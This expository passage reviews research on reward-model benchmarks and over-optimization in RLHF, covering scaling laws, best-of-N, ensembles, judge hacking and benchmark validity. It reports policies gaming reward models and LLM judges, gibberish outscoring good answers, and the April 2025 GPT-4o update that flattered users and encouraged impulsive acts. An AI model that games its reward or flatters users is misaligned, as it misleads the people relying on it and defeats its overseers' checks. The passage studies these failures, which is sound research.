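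Language models wrote most of the altered answers in RM-Bench and RewardHackBench, and the paraphrases in reWordBench. This can bias the results if a reward model scores a particular language model's style higher or lower. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between rewards and how typical each answer was of a particular language model's writing. It averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. This bias should cancel out in RM-Bench except on the harmful requests, where GPT-4o wrote the right answers and a Llama model wrote the wrong ones. In the legal part of RewardHackBench, attorneys prepared the correct answers and GPT-5-mini wrote the flawed ones. Rewarding GPT-5-mini's phrasing would therefore lower a reward model's score there even if it assessed the law accurately, and penalizing that phrasing would raise it.

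Fixed pairs can also test only for flaws that someone has already thought of. RM-Bench varies length and markdown because Chatbot Arena had already singled them out in its style control, and RewardHackBench's legal patterns are ones lawyers know to look for. A reward model could pass every test here and still overrate an odd phrase that nobody has tried. Training a policy to get high scores from that model may uncover the phrase.

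## What happens when a policy is optimized against the reward model

Suppose a reward model badly overrates one odd phrase, and the starting policy uses it in one answer out of 10,000. A benchmark with 2,000 pairs from that policy has 4,000 answers, and there is a 67% chance that none of them contains the phrase. The reward model could then get every pair right. During PPO the policy writes far more than 4,000 answers, so the phrase will probably turn up, and its high reward could lead the policy to use it in most answers.

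The reward model also becomes less accurate as the policy changes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tracked a reward model's accuracy on answers from the policy in training. With an ordinary training method, accuracy fell toward 50% as the policy moved away from its starting point. A test on the starting policy's answers would not have shown this decline. The reward kept rising while true quality collapsed, which researchers call over-optimization. The paper's method kept accuracy around 60%.

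### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The usual measure of this movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one prompt,

KL = sum over answers of P(answer) · log(P(answer) / P₀(answer))

where P is the probability under the trained policy and P₀ the probability under the starting model. Two identical models have a KL of zero. If the starting model gives each of two answers half the time and the trained policy gives the first one 90% of the time, the KL is 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2, or 0.37. The drift penalty in PPO is a constant times the log ratio for each answer, so its average is that constant times the KL.

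Best-of-N selection leaves the model alone but changes which answers users see, so it has a KL too:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

To see why, we can rank every answer the model might write by its reward, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The chance that all N sampled answers rank below u is u^N, so selecting the best one multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by N · u^(N−1). The KL is the average log of this factor over the selected answers. That log is log N + (N − 1) log u, and log u averages −1/N over the selected answers. The KL is therefore log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.64 for N = 4 and 2.50 for N = 32.

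### A large reward model in place of people

Asking people to judge answers at every stage of optimization would cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model instead of people. This "gold" model was the six-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher gold score as chosen. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for testing.

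They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, once with best-of-N and once with PPO, and recorded both scores along the way. The proxy score is what the optimization tries to raise, and the gold score counts as true quality. As optimization went on, the gold score rose at first and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL, and measuring quality from the starting policy's average, they fitted these curves:

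best-of-N: true gain = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: true gain = d · (α − β · log d)

α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve then bends back down. Both differ between the two methods and across reward models.

The slope of the best-of-N curve is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = α/(2β). Putting that distance back into the formula gives a peak height of α²/(4β). One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the peak's position. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

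| N | KL | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 32 | 2.50 | 1.58 | 0.96 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 1,000 answers is no better here than choosing from 32, and it takes about 30 times as much computation. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues doubt that the formula for this curve holds very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

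The best-of-N formula is unusually well supported. The researchers chose it using results up to N = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well.

The main weakness of the method is that it uses a gold reward model in place of human judges. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the proxy's highest-scoring answer was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 to 1,000 answers, it was an irrelevant sentence about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, which is higher than the score for the correct answer. The experiment measures how the proxy departs from the gold model, so it doesn't capture any errors the gold model itself makes in predicting what people prefer.

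### Why true quality falls

Part of the problem is ordinary noise. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow a bell curve. The answers with the highest proxy scores then tend to be good answers that also had lucky errors. Only a share of the apparent gain is real:

real share = variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of error)

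If the two variances are equal, half of the gain is real. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used this model to connect over-optimization with pairwise accuracy. They solved the equations numerically, but there is also an exact formula:

real share = sin²(180° · (accuracy − 0.5))

If a reward model orders 60% of random pairs correctly, optimizing a policy against it would produce about 10% of the apparent gain. That share would rise to half at 75% accuracy and about 90% at 90% accuracy.

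But noise of this kind can't make true quality fall. Part of each gain in the proxy score is always real, so quality would keep rising, only more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mostly from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the data, past the point where extra length helps.

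Wen and colleagues tested whether a reward model's accuracy is enough to predict how much true quality falls when a policy is optimized against it. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs, with a different share of the labels flipped for each, and used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. Proxies with similar accuracy led to quite different amounts of over-optimization, so noise can't be the only problem. With one gold model, true quality hardly fell as N grew, while with another it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy.

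### What moves the peak

Larger proxies did better in Gao and colleagues' experiment, mainly because β shrank as the reward model grew. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. A six-billion-parameter policy started with higher quality and gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL.

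Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured the effect of data more precisely. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, and selected from up to 8,192 answers. The highest true gain grew very slowly, roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root rises by 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and by less than 3% if the data doubles again. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

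They also proved an upper limit on the gain in a simplified model of the problem:

true gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread in true quality, and p the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm of M, the limit stops rising because the comparisons hold too little information to guide the policy further. A developer should therefore let the policy drift further only as the logarithm of M grows. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested this with human preferences or an actual training run. In place of reinforcement learning, they reweighted a fixed pool of answers.

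The evidence on the drift penalty is mixed. In Gao and colleagues' runs, it worked like stopping early and gave no better quality at any given KL, although they warn that this may depend on their settings. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with open models and mislabelled 25% of the training pairs to imitate human disagreement. With a single reward model, a large penalty prevented over-optimization in PPO but considerably reduced quality.

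They instead trained five reward models on the same pairs with different random seeds and used the lowest of the five scores. An answer then gets a high reward only if all five models score it highly. This prevented over-optimization in best-of-N selection, even with 12,500 answers. In PPO, it worked with a drift penalty one twentieth the size that a single reward model needed. But the five models probably share any bias in their training data, and taking the lowest score can't remove an error they all make.

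Collecting fresh comparisons during training should also help. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add β · d · log k to the final quality. They assume, without checking, that α and β stay the same in every round.

### Whether 32 candidates resemble RLHF

Frick and colleagues designed PPE to predict how well a reward model will work in RLHF, but its best-of-K curves stop at 32 candidates, where the KL is 2.50. Most of Coste and colleagues' PPO runs stayed below a KL of 150, which is 60 times as large.

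That comparison overstates the difference. Coste and colleagues note that their PPO and best-of-N figures use different scales. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needs far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, and they advise against using KL to compare the two methods. A policy can change its wording a great deal without affecting either score.

The rise in the proxy score is a better guide, because the two methods look much more alike when plotted against it. If the scores for a prompt follow a bell curve, the best of 32 answers averages about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Developers can measure how far PPO has raised their policy's average reward on the same scale. Choosing the best of 32 candidates reasonably approximates training that raised it by two standard deviations, but even 10,000 candidates would be too few for a rise of four.

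Best-of-N also limits how much more likely an answer can become, and PPO does not. Selecting from 32 answers makes any one answer at most 32 times as likely, so the odd phrase that appeared once in 10,000 answers could appear in at most 0.32% of the selected ones. PPO could make it appear in nearly every answer. A best-of-N curve that falls before 32 is therefore a good reason to distrust a reward model, but a curve that keeps rising is only weak evidence of how a long PPO run would turn out.

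A moderate N is a sound choice for developers who only want to select answers. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves the best possible win rate, provided the reward model ranks most pairs of the language model's ordinary answers correctly. They also confirm that a very large N can still lead to reward hacking, and propose a variant whose guarantee does not weaken as N grows.

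### Turning over-optimization into a score

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, reduced the two curves to one number. They fit a curve f to true quality and a curve g to the proxy score, and compute

γ = area between f and g / area under f

If γ is zero, the curves coincide. For the invented curve in the table above, γ is 0.68 with a proxy score that rises linearly (g = d) up to N = 1,024.

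Kim and colleagues call γ the degree of over-optimization, but the formula measures any gap between the curves, whether or not quality falls. Suppose true quality rises at half the rate of the proxy score. Then γ is 1, which is worse than 0.68, even though more optimization always improves true quality.

They measured γ for 14 reward models on 500 mathematics problems, where true quality is simply whether the answer is correct. This takes over 500,000 scored answers per reward model, too many for a routine benchmark, so they looked for a cheaper test that gives similar results. They tried 16 designs. This table shows how well five of them tracked γ, as R² (1 is a perfect straight-line fit):

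| Correct answers | Wrong answers | R² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| one, written by a person | one, from an early GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 |
| one by GPT-4o, in three styles | one by GPT-4o, in three styles | 0.41 |
| one, rewritten by GPT-4o | one, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| one, rewritten by GPT-4o | nine, from various models | 0.94 |
| three, from various models | three, from various models | 0.94 |

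The first row describes how RewardBench builds its mathematics pairs, and the second describes the design of RM-Bench. RewardBench's human solutions average 219 tokens, about half the length of the step-by-step solutions that GPT-4o wrote from them, so a reward model can use length to pick the correct answer. RM-Bench restyles one answer three times, which adds little variety, whereas answers from different models contain different mistakes.

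The designs that tracked γ best were not the best at predicting PPO results. One design with an R² near 0.9 for γ reached 0.74 for PPO, while another reached 0.83. Kim and colleagues conclude that benchmark designers should use γ as a check rather than as the target. With only 14 reward models, the difference between 0.74 and 0.83 could also be due to chance.

Other researchers look at the highest scores separately because those influence training the most. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that average rewards can hide disagreement among the top answers, and compares the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes auditing the top-scoring answers before deployment, alongside an independent check of which answers are correct. It warns that the audit could also help someone exploit a weak reward model.

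LLM judges can fail in the same way. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They measured hacking by how well the judge's verdicts correlated with the correct answers. The correlation fell steadily during training, and accuracy began to decline while the reward was still rising.

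The correlation stayed stable for much longer when the policy also wrote a critique of each solution for the judge to read. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with critiques and 72.6% without them, and with critiques it did not decline afterwards. The steadier accuracy is more useful than the extra two points, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when the peak has passed. The critiques needed a word limit because in early runs without one, they kept getting longer and led the judge to reject almost every solution.

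Optimization can also expose failures much stranger than the flaws RewardHackBench tests for. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that a reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2 can score gibberish above good reference answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI explains what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

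OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Changes to memory and the use of fresher data may also have contributed, though each change had looked beneficial on its own.

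The offline tests covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI's safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good test results and the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

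The user trial was poorly suited to finding this problem because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the reward.

OpenAI does not describe the episode as over-optimization, and it did not publish how quality changed during training. Less training might have avoided the problem, or the mix of rewards might have been wrong from the start. Either way, training rewarded something that the offline tests did not measure. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches over behavior problems even when user trials look good.

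## Whether benchmark scores predict the trained model

OpenAI tested a finished chatbot and still missed its sycophancy. Developers hope reward-model benchmarks can do even more by predicting, before any training, which reward model will lead to the best answers or the best policy. To check this, researchers have to use many reward models in the same way and compare the results with the benchmark scores. The few teams that have done so report correlations from about 0.9 to below zero, partly because they used the reward models for different purposes.

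### Picking from finished answers

Best-of-N selection is the use of reward models that takes the least compute to check, because every reward model can choose from the same answers. Malik and colleagues had one language model write 16 answers to each prompt from seven existing tests, which cover mathematics, code, reasoning, factual questions, precise instructions and general chat. They then calculated the test results for each of 113 reward models as if it had picked the answers. These results had a correlation of 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores, with a rough 95% interval of 0.82 to 0.91.

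Among the scores for separate skills, Factuality correlated most strongly with the average result, and Math was especially good at predicting results in mathematics and code. Focus and Ties were less predictive, but none of the seven tests measures those skills directly.

The 113 reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. A developer usually has to choose among a few good ones. If the link between score and result stays the same but the candidates' scores lie closer together, the correlation falls to

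r · u / √(1 − r² + r² · u²)

where r is the original correlation and u is the candidates' spread divided by the original spread. Starting from 0.87, half the spread gives 0.66 and a quarter gives 0.40. RewardBench 2 is therefore better at ruling out poor reward models than at ordering the best ones.

Wen and colleagues compared best-of-N with PPO directly. They used the ten reward models from their over-optimization experiment for both, again with each in turn as the true standard. For each of the 90 combinations, they computed how much of the possible improvement the policy achieved:

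share achieved = (quality with the reward model − starting quality) / (quality with the true standard − starting quality)

If optimizing for the true standard raises quality from 2 to 6, and optimizing for another reward model raises it from 2 to 5, the second gain is a 0.75 share of the first. Accuracy on RewardBench's pairs correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO.

A reward model's accuracy in one subject was useful for predicting results in that subject only under best-of-N. Accuracy on mathematics then had a rank correlation of 0.61 with results on mathematics, while accuracy on other subjects had a correlation of at most 0.34 with those results. Under PPO, the correlation for accuracy on mathematics was only 0.15, lower than the 0.31 for accuracy on safety prompts. Wen and colleagues suggest that different types of prompt influence one another during PPO.

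They also found that expected calibration error predicted the results much less well than accuracy did. Its rank correlation with the results was 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO.

### Labelling answers for DPO

To test PPE, Frick and colleagues chose nine general-purpose reward models that did well on the first RewardBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, 7,000 of them from Chatbot Arena and the rest from MMLU-Pro and MATH. For each prompt, the team paired the answer a reward model scored highest, labelled as chosen, with one at a random rank, labelled as rejected. The random ranks were the same for every reward model. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs, so the nine resulting chatbots differed only in which reward model's scores had determined the labels.

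Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 blind votes on these chatbots and three unmodified Llama models. This table gives the results, with each reward model's accuracy on PPE's correctness pairs:

| Reward model that labelled the data | Correctness accuracy | Arena score |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 |
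| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 1189 |
| None (unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, which covers only the uncertainty in the votes. Each reward model was used to train a single chatbot, and repeating the training might have given somewhat different scores. The best of the nine chatbots scored 44 points above the worst, which means visitors would choose it over the worst about 56% of the time. Four chatbots scored 2 to 6 points below the unmodified Llama, too small a gap to show that training harmed them. Larger reward models did not do better. Nemotron, by far the largest, came last, and InternLM2-7B beat the 20-billion-parameter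 version by 31 points.

Pairwise accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted these results best, with a correlation of 0.77. The Spearman and Kendall measures, which test how well a reward model ranks whole chatbots, had almost no correlation with the results. Skywork's Gemma-based model, for example, had ranked chatbots well but judged single answers badly. Its ability to rank chatbots didn't help with DPO, because there it had to choose among 16 answers from the same chatbot.

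A reward model's accuracy in its weak subjects may predict the trained model's performance better than its average accuracy does. Frick and colleagues put each reward model's accuracy in six categories, such as coding and mathematics, on a common scale. When they used a value near the lowest of the six, the correlation with the trained model's performance rose from 0.77 to as much as 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any subject in which the reward model is weak. With only nine reward models, though, the two correlations are practically the same.

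Even the 0.77 is very uncertain. The usual approximation converts a correlation r from n cases into

z = ½ · log((1 + r) / (1 − r))

and then adds and subtracts 1.96 / √(n − 3). For r = 0.77 and n = 9, this gives 1.02 ± 0.80. Converting both ends back gives a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.95, so the true correlation could be weak or nearly perfect.

The researchers also compared many measures and highlighted the best one. The votes alone give seven measures in each of seven categories, or 49 correlations. With nine reward models, a useless measure would reach a correlation of 0.77 by chance less than 1% of the time, but the best of 49 independent useless measures would reach it about 31% of the time. The real measures overlap heavily, so the risk is lower, and most people would have chosen pairwise accuracy in advance. Still, the measure that scores best in such a comparison will tend to do less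 well in a new experiment.

Removing a single reward model, Athene-RM-70B, also lowers the correlation between correctness accuracy and Arena scores in the table from about 0.60 to 0.33. The two Athene models are closely related, so their ranking first and second is weaker evidence than if two unrelated models had done so. Four PPE authors had also worked on Athene, but the votes were blind, which rules out favoritism in the scores.

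Visitors to the same site cast both the votes in the benchmark and the votes on the finished chatbots, so a shared taste for long or heavily formatted answers could raise the correlation. When Frick and colleagues corrected the final scores for style, the correlations with the vote-based measures fell slightly, while those with the correctness measures did not change.

Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the trained models' results. This is weaker evidence against RewardBench than it sounds, because Malik and colleagues had picked reward models that did well on it. The scores therefore covered a narrow range, where chance can easily decide the sign of a correlation. The team also suspects that some developers tuned their reward models to the benchmark, because scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed less for other developers' models than for the team's own.

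### When the policy keeps changing

Malik and colleagues used PPO with 17 reward models to train the same eight-billion-parameter Tulu model. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and a version trained with DPO on similar preference data scored 60.3. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 led to PPO policies about as good as the DPO version.

The researchers tried several training settings for each reward model and reported the best checkpoint. This can hide differences between reward models, because a policy that improves briefly and then collapses may look as good as one that stays good.

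The result also holds only for reward models that suited the policy. Others with top RewardBench 2 scores often failed to improve the policy. The biggest drop came with reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct instead of Tulu, even though both descend from the same base model. Results also fell when a reward model had trained only on the Skywork pairs, whose prompts differed from those in the PPO run. A weaker drift penalty did not close the gap. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model, instead of using the finished reward model.

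DPO seems less sensitive to this kind of mismatch. In PPE's experiment, InternLM2-7B-Reward only compared answers that the starting model had already written. Its labels produced the third-best chatbot, even though it belongs to a different model family from Llama.

PPO may also need different test pairs from best-of-N. Wen and colleagues sorted answers by true quality and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. The most predictive pairs for best-of-N compared a middling answer with a poor one, while those for PPO compared a top answer with a middling one. PPO shifts the policy further than best-of-N does, so it depends more on how the reward model orders good answers.

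### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A reward model can order a policy's answers perfectly and still give them nearly the same score. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this through reward variance:

reward variance = average of (reward − average reward)² over the answers the policy writes to a prompt

Suppose a policy writes a good answer to some prompt 10% of the time, a fair one 45% and a poor one 45%. It almost never writes gibberish. Two reward models score these answers as follows:

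| Answer | Probability | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fair | 45% | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Poor | 45% | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Gibberish | almost 0 | 0 | 0 |

Model A orders all six pairs correctly. Model B gets one pair wrong, scoring the fair answer below the poor one. But the reward variance is only 0.00004 under model A, compared with 0.067 under model B.

PPO belongs to a family of methods called policy gradient. In a simple version of these methods, training pushes each answer up or down by

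push = probability of the answer · (its reward − average reward)

The average reward is 0.9865 under model A and 0.235 under model B. The push on the good answer is 0.1 · 0.0135 = 0.00135 under model A and 0.1 · 0.765 = 0.0765 under model B. Model B, although less accurate, pushes the policy toward the good answer about 57 times as strongly. Most of model A's reward range separates gibberish from everything else, which is useless to a policy that rarely writes gibberish.

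Rescaling the scores for this prompt alone would help, but in a real reward model it would also magnify random errors. Both models' scores already run from 0 to 1, so putting them on the same overall scale would not help.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount grows at least in proportion to 1 / (reward variance)^(1/3). If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times as long. For best-of-N, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

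They tested the theory on a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, with the reward model ArmoRM standing in for true quality. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other models' answers. A sixth kept ArmoRM's order but had its scores squeezed together. These are four of the six, with ArmoRM for comparison:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
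|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Early in training, optimizing for an imperfect reward model could even raise the ArmoRM score faster than optimizing for ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the gains from imperfect models leveled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

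Across the six reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the policy's improvement after one pass through the data. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's answers and 0.94 for an average of variance and accuracy. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is usually harmful, because there were only six models and the researchers built the squeezed model specifically to separate accuracy from variance.

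High reward variance is not enough either. Razin and colleagues also trained several policies with four public reward models. Training with RM-Gemma-2B, which had the highest variance, produced the largest rise in the reward it assigned, but quality did not rise as much because the model was too inaccurate. The best of the four depended on the policy, which could partly explain the mismatch between Llama-based reward models and Tulu.

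### Errors that do no harm

Model B's mistake in the example helps. Under model A, the push on the fair answer is 0.45 · 0.0035, or about 0.0016, slightly more than the push on the good answer, so the policy at first moves more toward the fair answer than toward the good one. Under model B, the policy moves away from the fair answer because its score is below average.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that a mediocre answer can hold up training for an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough at the start. They classify a reward model's errors by their effect on the policy:

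| Error | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful, because the policy may learn to write it |
| A common bad answer gets a middling score | Harmful, because the policy may get stuck on it |
| A wrong score is below the policy's average reward | Usually harmless, because training discourages that answer anyway |
| An answer that the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Usually harmless, because it has little influence |
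| A common mediocre answer gets a low score | Can help, because the policy moves on to better answers |

The proof of the claim about rare answers covers only a limited amount of training. How rare an answer has to be depends on how long training lasts, and the required probability shrinks exponentially with training time. An odd phrase could therefore still turn up and spread during a long PPO run.

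An experiment by Shang and colleagues supports the claim about mediocre answers. They trained the language model Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once; one such constraint was to start the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier at first, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only full success could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, either reward tended to work.

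The researchers also propose a more forgiving version of accuracy. For a pair, it counts the reward model as correct if

rejected score < the larger of the chosen score and the policy's average reward

Suppose a reward model gives the policy's answers an average score of 5, the chosen answer 3 and the rejected one 4. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but the new version doesn't, because training would discourage both answers. However, if a benchmark's answers are all much worse than the policy's, a reward model could order them at random and still get a nearly perfect score.

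To compare the two versions, Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, three times each. The forgiving version usually predicted improvement better, but the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much less predictive than accuracy on examples from the training set.

With 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.8, so no single result here is strong evidence. The researchers again used ArmoRM's scores as a proxy for true quality. ArmoRM itself scores only 66.5 on RewardBench 2, so a rise in the scores it gives is an imperfect sign of better answers. But the researchers saw similar trends when they used a different reward model or a GPT model as the judge instead.

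### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Researchers can also test the reasons that a generative reward model writes. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two models with almost the same accuracy, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. They scored 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written critiques, and were also within a point of each other on pairs from RewardBench 2 and PPE. The researchers then used each model to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B and got much worse with RRM-32B.

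The researchers suspected that RRM-32B often reached the right verdict for a bad reason. In their example, a user describes freezing during a presentation, and a judge prefers a comforting answer to a cold, clinical one only because the comforting answer has a bulleted list. A policy trained with this judge could learn to add bulleted lists rather than to comfort the user.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each pair, drawing on the human critiques where they existed. It then checked whether a judge's reasons covered the same decisive points. On the HelpSteer3 pairs that RRM-32B got right, its reasons failed this check 59% of the time, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Lai and colleagues define a stricter score:

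fidelity = pairs with the right verdict and matching reasons / all pairs

RRM-32B's fidelity on HelpSteer3 is therefore 0.747 · 0.41, or about 31%, against 44.5% for Qwen3-14B. The next table gives the correlations with the average quality of the trained policies:

| Measure | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 pairs | PPE votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of verdicts | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Fidelity | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

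Much of this contrast comes from one judge, RRM-32B. The comparison appears to cover seven judges: RRM-32B, two Qwen models and two further-trained versions of each. When RRM-32B is excluded, the correlations calculated from the published scores are 0.81 on HelpSteer3, 0.66 on RewardBench 2 and 0.65 on PPE for accuracy, and 0.90, 0.81 and 0.92 for fidelity. Fidelity is still the better predictor on all three, but accuracy is much more useful than it appears when RRM-32B is included.

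The training results support checking a judge's reasons as well as its verdicts. When Lai and colleagues trained the eight-billion-parameter Qwen judge on verdicts alone, its accuracy on the RewardBench 2 pairs rose from 82.7% to 89.2%. But a policy trained with it averaged 57.6 on eight tests, slightly below the 58.1 for a policy trained with the original judge. Rewarding the judge only when both its verdict and its reasons were right raised the policy's average to 59.7. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the same change raised the policy's average from 59.4 to 61.7.

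Gemini both wrote the reference explanations and graded the matches, so a judge can get a higher fidelity score by reasoning as Gemini does. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a pair may have several valid explanations. A judge's written reasons may also differ from what determined its verdict. Fidelity can't be measured for a scalar reward model, because it doesn't output reasons.

### Matching the test to the use

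The correlations between ordinary accuracy and results are generally lower for online training, where the policy keeps writing new answers:

| Study | Use | Reward models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | best-of-N | 113 | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | best-of-N | 10 | 0.75 |
| Frick and colleagues | DPO | 9 | 0.77 |
| Wen and colleagues | PPO | 10 | 0.64 |
| Lai and colleagues | online training | 7 | 0.22 to 0.38 |
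| Shang and colleagues | online training | 13 | below 0.4 |

Best-of-N and the version of DPO that Frick and colleagues tested need only the right order among a fixed set of answers. Online training also depends on the size of the gaps between scores and on how the reward model handles answers nobody has seen yet. But the studies used different reward models and measured quality differently, so the difference in use can't explain the whole decline in correlation. Wen and colleagues made the fairest comparison because they tested the same ten reward models in both uses, and their correlation fell only from 0.75 to 0.64.

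The studies also seem to disagree about whose answers a test should contain. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing reward models on answers by the policy, the language model they planned to optimize. Razin and colleagues found that reward models worked poorly for training, and tended to cause reward hacking, when they were accurate on other models' answers but not on the policy's. The results probably differ because the teams made their reward models differently. Wen and colleagues flipped labels at random, which should cause errors on every kind of answer, so almost any sample would reveal them. Razin and colleagues varied whose answers the reward models trained on, so the errors depended on who had written the answer. Public reward models also differ in their training data, so Razin and colleagues' experiments are more relevant to choosing among them.

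A test should also use the same standard of quality as the final product. Ma and colleagues report that Personalized RewardBench predicts best-of-N and PPO results better than earlier benchmarks for personal preferences do. They judged the resulting answers by users' personal criteria, which they had also used to label the benchmark. Their result is good evidence for developers who want personalized answers, but it provides little evidence about mathematics or safety.

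Before a long PPO run, a developer can use a public benchmark to discard weak reward models, then test the rest on the policy's own answers to its training prompts. Measuring accuracy requires people or a program to label some pairs of answers, but reward variance can be measured without labels. Shang and colleagues point out that sampling these answers takes little compute compared with training, and that the same sample can be used to test every reward model.
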